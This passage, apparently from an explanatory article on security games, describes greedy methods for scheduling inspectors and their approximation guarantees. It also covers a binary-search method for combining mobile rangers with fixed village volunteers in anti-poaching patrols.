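If only full deterrence counts, this method always achieves at least half of the best possible benefit. No other use of the time has a better return, so the greedy plan and the first location that didn't fit are together worth at least as much as the optimum. One of them must therefore be worth at least half of it. Jalota and colleagues proved the same guarantee for greedy methods in their full model, including the case where people at the same location gain different amounts from cheating.

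They also proved that a greedy method with one extra inspector does at least as well as the best possible plan without that inspector. In the example, a second inspector raises the greedy plan's value from 2 to 12, while the best plan for one inspector is worth 10. For a large organisation, this is much stronger than the guarantee of one half. An agency with 1,000 inspectors can match its best plan by hiring one more, a 0.1 per cent increase in staff, and using the greedy method instead of trying to solve an NP-hard problem.

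In a case study of parking at Stanford University, the methods raised predicted permit income by more than $300,000 a year, or about 2 per cent. The guarantees hold only if there are few other restrictions on where inspectors can go. If restrictions of any form are allowed, the natural greedy method can be arbitrarily far from the optimum.

### Rangers who move and villagers who don't

Some guards can't be divided among targets. *Improving Community-Participated Patrol for Anti-Poaching* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes patrols in a tiger habitat in north-east China. Professional rangers there change areas every week, so their time can be split among targets in any proportion. But each volunteer from a nearby village patrols the same two-by-two-kilometre square for the whole season, which adds a fixed amount of coverage to one target.

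This can waste coverage. In the game with values 10, 6 and 2, suppose a villager provides coverage of 0.7 and the rangers provide 0.3. If all of it were divisible, the defender could limit the poacher's expected gain to 3.75. The best place for the villager is target 1, which needs only 0.625, so 0.075 is wasted. The rangers can then cover target 2 only 30 per cent of the time, and the poacher can expect to gain 4.2 by attacking it.

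Wu and colleagues first wrote the problem as a mixed-integer program and then found a faster method, a two-dimensional binary search. It tries each target in turn as the one the poacher will attack. For a given number of villagers and amount of ranger time at that target, a quick check shows whether the other targets can be made no more attractive:

1. Calculate the coverage that each of the other targets needs.
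2. Assign villagers wherever all of their coverage would be useful.
3. Send any remaining villagers to the targets with the largest gaps.
4. Check whether the rangers have enough time to fill the gaps that are left.

One binary search finds the largest number of villagers that the defender can place at the attacked target, and another finds the largest amount of ranger time that can be added. The total work grows as n² times the number of halvings needed for the desired accuracy. With a million targets, 30 halvings and a billion steps a second, this takes about eight hours, and different computers can try different targets at the same time. Wu and colleagues also give an exact method, but its running time grows as n⁴ log n, so the same problem would take hundreds of millions of years.

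If the game is zero-sum, the defender doesn't have to try each target separately. The same check can test a single threshold for all the targets, so a binary search is enough. Each guess takes a few passes through the list, so a million targets should again take only seconds.
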